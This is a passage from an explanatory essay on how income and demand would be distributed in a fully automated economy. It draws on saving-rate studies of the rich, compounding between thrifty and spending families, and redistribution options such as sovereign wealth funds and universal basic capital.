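Faster ships make the settled region larger but don't change these percentages. Even at the speed of light, settlers could reach only somewhat more than ten thousand stars within a century. An economy that started out using all of the Sun's output and grew by 30 percent a year would by then need the output of about 250 billion Suns. It could grow faster than its territory only by getting more value out of each star every year. In a flat galaxy like ours, the settled region would eventually grow more slowly still, because ships leaving the galaxy's disk would soon run out of stars.

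## Who will hold the income, and will they spend it?

If machines do most of the work, most income will go to the people who own them. Demand would then depend less on whether the average person's wants are met and more on what a small number of owners want. The spending of today's rich is a rough guide to what those owners would want.

### How much the rich save

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, used American surveys that followed the same households through the 1980s. They measured saving both as the change in a household's wealth, which includes rises in the price of its house or shares, and as active saving, which excludes them. The table gives median saving as a percentage of income for people in their forties.

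| Income group | Change in wealth, first survey | Change in wealth, second survey | Active saving, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Middle fifth | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| Top fifth | 24% | 19% | 14% |
| Top 5 percent | 37% | – | – |
| Top 1 percent | 51% | – | – |

The figure for the top 1 percent comes from about 100 households and could be 20 points too high or too low. But saving rates rise with income on every measure, and they still do when the economists estimate lifetime income from education or from earnings in other years. So the rich households were probably not just having a good year.

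Demand also depends on how much of an extra dollar people spend. Comparing the top two fifths, Dynan and colleagues found that richer households saved 43 cents of each additional dollar. When they followed the same households as their incomes changed, the top fifth saved about 25 cents. By those estimates, the rich spend 57 to 75 cents of an extra dollar, whereas Imas assumed that owners spend 20. If owners spent that much, output in his example of a demand collapse would fall by roughly 30 to 40 percent instead of nearly half. But the owners of a fully automated economy would be far richer than the top fifth in the 1980s and might spend less of each dollar.

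A high saving rate doesn't show that someone has run out of wants. Dynan and colleagues found that worry about income and medical bills explained high saving rates better than most other explanations. Households with children saved no more than childless ones, so people were not saving mainly for their own children.

### Why capital gains change the answer

Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so its tax records show what nearly every household owns. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2021) uses these records for 2005 to 2015. Excluding capital gains, households with positive wealth saved about 7 percent of their income, however rich they were. When capital gains were included, the rate rose to about 50 percent for the wealthiest 1 percent.

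Fagereng and colleagues explain the gap with two people who each earn $100,000 and save $10,000 of it. One owns nothing else, and the other owns assets worth $1 million, which rise in price by 2 percent. If the second person doesn't sell, her wealth grows by $30,000 on an income of $120,000, counting the price gain as income, so her saving rate is 25 percent instead of 10. They call this "saving by holding."

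Whether such saving helps the economy to grow depends on why the price rose. If investors accept lower returns and bid up the price of a company's shares, nobody has built anything. But if the company keeps $100 of profit and spends it on a data centre, its shares may rise by about $100. The owner's $100 counts as a capital gain and not as active saving, although the company has made a real investment on her behalf. So leaving out all capital gains understates the saving that pays for machines, and counting all of them overstates it.

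The Norwegian result also may not carry over to explosive growth. In standard theory, owners have little reason to spend a capital gain if their dividends stay the same, and Fagereng and colleagues think this explains what they found. If machines become more productive, dividends rise too, and the same theory predicts that owners will sell some shares and spend more.

In the United States, the rich seem to save more even without capital gains. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025), a preliminary Federal Reserve staff paper, compares the wealth of households aged 48 to 62, including pensions, with their lifetime earnings. Excluding unrealised capital gains, wealth was about 0.20 times lifetime earnings for the bottom 60 percent of earners and 0.71 times for the top 2 percent. Llanes and colleagues point out that ranking people by wealth, as the Norwegian study did,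 puts many retirees and young heirs near the top, and neither group saves much. Among Norwegians aged 30 to 59, wealthier people do actively save more. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* reports a similar American result, with top earners saving 10 to 20 percentage points more than the bottom 90 percent of people born in the same years.

### Where the savings went

Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, estimated saving by the richest 1 percent of Americans in two ways. They subtracted spending from income, and measured how much wealth grew after removing changes in asset prices. Both methods showed that the group's yearly saving rose by about 3 percent of national income from the 1960s and 1970s to the years after 2000.

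Investment did not rise. Instead, governments and other households borrowed the savings of the rich. The top 1 percent financed about 30 percent of the rise in the net household debt of the bottom 90 percent between 1982 and 2007. In a 2026 revision using tax records up to 2019, Mian and colleagues find that the savings of the rich financed much of the rise in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and in federal debt afterwards.

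Atif Mian, writing for the IMF (2026), says that this kind of demand is fragile because consumer debt produces no income to repay it. He suggests that impatient lenders or regulation may explain why firms didn't invest more, but he does not settle the question. The period suggests that saving does not automatically turn into machines. Data centres may be different, because the companies building them can use far more capital than most firms could in those decades.

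### The owner who never has enough

Mark Zuckerberg spends money on martial arts instructors and on dancers for his wife's birthday, but as Patel pointed out, most of his wealth is Meta stock. When Meta builds data centres instead of paying dividends, Zuckerberg is in effect saving, and his wealth affects what the economy produces through what Meta buys.

As with the two savers who differed over human-made goods, an owner who never has enough ends up with most of the wealth, and Trammell concluded that total spending would come to look like his. The growth of a person's wealth is:

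growth of wealth = saving rate × return

Suppose two families start with equal wealth and have no income except a 30 percent annual return on it. One saves 90 percent of its income and the other 40 percent, so the first family's wealth grows by 27 percent a year and the second's by 12 percent.

| Years | Thrifty family's share of wealth | Growth of their combined wealth | Share of their combined income consumed |
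|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 78% | 24% | 21% |
| 20 | 93% | 26% | 14% |
| 30 | 98% | 27% | 11% |

After about 14 years, the thrifty family also consumes more than the other, although it spends only a tenth of its income. What the economy makes then depends mainly on the wants of the family that is hardest to satisfy.

The thrifty family's share grows quickly mainly because returns are high. At a return of 5 percent, the family would own only 62 percent after twenty years, which may help to explain why thrifty people don't already own most of the economy. Even at a return of 30 percent, thrifty families that began with 1 percent of all wealth would need about 37 years to reach half. But some of the people most likely to be this thrifty, such as Elon Musk, are already among the richest in the world.

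### What could stop them

Heirs often squander fortunes, as Trammell noted. Patel added that, before index funds, even careful heirs couldn't easily buy a share of the whole economy, so they missed the few companies that produced most of the growth. The Norwegian records support the claim that heirs save less, since active saving drops sharply among the wealthiest people in their twenties. But twenty years of 30 percent growth fits inside one career. If heirs took over after that and saved only 40 percent of their income, they would still own 93 percent of the wealth, and growth would fall to 12 percent.

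Gifts to charity might not disperse a fortune either. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. If a foundation paid out only that much while earning 30 percent, its wealth would grow by about 25 percent a year, nearly as fast as the thrifty family's. A donor who wanted the money spent would have to require the foundation to spend it by a fixed date.

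Taxes would have to be heavy to keep the two families' shares of wealth equal. If the government took half of both families' returns and spent the money, the thrifty family would still own about 80 percent of their combined wealth after twenty years. Keeping the shares equal would require taking about 12 percent of the thrifty family's wealth every year and nothing from the other's. The 0.5 percent wealth tax that Patel mentioned as an example would make almost no difference. American taxes on capital gains are light. *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) puts the effective rate at only 5 percent and finds that the richest 1 percent receive 45 percent of the gains.

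Returns could also fall, as Imas expects if people tire of what machines make. If the return were 10 percent from the start, the thrifty family would own 72 percent after twenty years. Falling returns matter less to an owner who wants the machines themselves, such as someone building a city on Mars, though she still needs enough income to keep building.

Governments could take the fortunes. Suppose each of 100 thrifty families had a 5 percent chance every year of losing everything, while 100 spending families that started out equally rich lost nothing. After twenty years, about 36 of the thrifty families would still have their fortunes, and together they would own 82 percent of the remaining wealth. But a government that takes one such fortune would probably take the others at the same time. The survivors' growing wealth can make up for unrelated losses, but not for a law that applies to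 all of them, and a population that owned 7 percent of the wealth would have good reason to vote for such a law.

### Spreading the income

Redistribution to support demand is an old idea. Marriner Eccles, who later ran the Federal Reserve, told the US Senate in 1933 to take enough of the surplus of the rich "to enable consumers to consume and business to operate at a profit." Modern proposals could raise consumption only until the recipients also had enough. Until then, they differ in how long their effect would last.

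Cash payments would work fastest. In the two-family example, moving $100 of income from the thrifty family to the other would raise consumption by $50 and cut saving by $50. That helps if the saving would otherwise have sat idle, but it slows growth if the saving would have paid for machines. The extra consumption lasts only as long as the payments do, and Imas worries about people depending on whoever is in power for their basic needs. If the government borrows from the rich to make the payments, Mian argues that its deficits have to be large enough to prevent a slump but small enough to keep the debt stable, and he thinks the United States was already near the upper limit in 2019.

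A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares for its citizens, could raise consumption permanently. Imas favours this approach and cites Alaska, whose fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund is much larger, at around $350,000 per citizen, and the government aims to spend only about 3 percent of it a year. Suppose a fund held $10,000 for each person, earned 30 percent each year and also paid out 3 percent of its value. It would grow by 27 percent a year, as fast as the thrifty family's wealth. The yearly dividend would start at $300 and reach about $36,000 after twenty years.

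Imas wants to forbid people from selling their stakes, since some would sell because of an emergency, a bad decision or a scam. Someone who sold the $10,000 stake on the first day would give up more than $10,000 in dividends over the next ten years, as well as a stake worth about $109,000 at the end of that time.

Universal basic capital would give people shares. The United States has begun a small version, in which the Treasury puts $1,000 into a stock-market account for each child born a citizen from 2025 to 2028. The accounts opened to contributions in July 2026, and the children generally can't withdraw money before they turn 18. The $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18 at a 7 percent return, and to about $112,000 at 30 percent. People who kept their shares and spent only part of the return would consume more permanently, while those who sold would consume more only briefly.

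Shares would do little for someone who lost her job this year. Trammell suggested that the government could pay for the shares with a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, which would lower demand at first. The government would also have to choose the right companies. Patel asked what would happen if people held shares in Anthropic but an unknown robotics firm took over the market. Trammell thinks this problem is manageable because privately held companies make up well under 20 percent of the value of American firms above a minimal size.

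Poorer countries have the most unmet wants, but they own little of the AI industry. Official aid from rich countries is about $200 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of world output. If aid kept that share while the world economy grew 30 percent a year, it would reach about $2.8 trillion a year after ten years, or $2,800 for each of the poorest billion people. That would raise their consumption a great deal, but only as long as donors kept paying.

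Owning shares abroad would give these countries an income that donors could not cut off. Trammell suggested that their governments could set up funds to invest in AI supply chains or subsidise their citizens' purchases of shares. At a return of 30 percent, $100 invested for each citizen would become about $1,400 in ten years, and the country could spend part of the return every year without shrinking the fund. The countries that need this most have the least to invest, so they would have to start early or receive the first shares as a gift. If every company ends up using AI much as companies now use electricity, an ordinary index fund would be enough. If a few firms keep most of the gains, a country that invested in others could miss out almost entirely.
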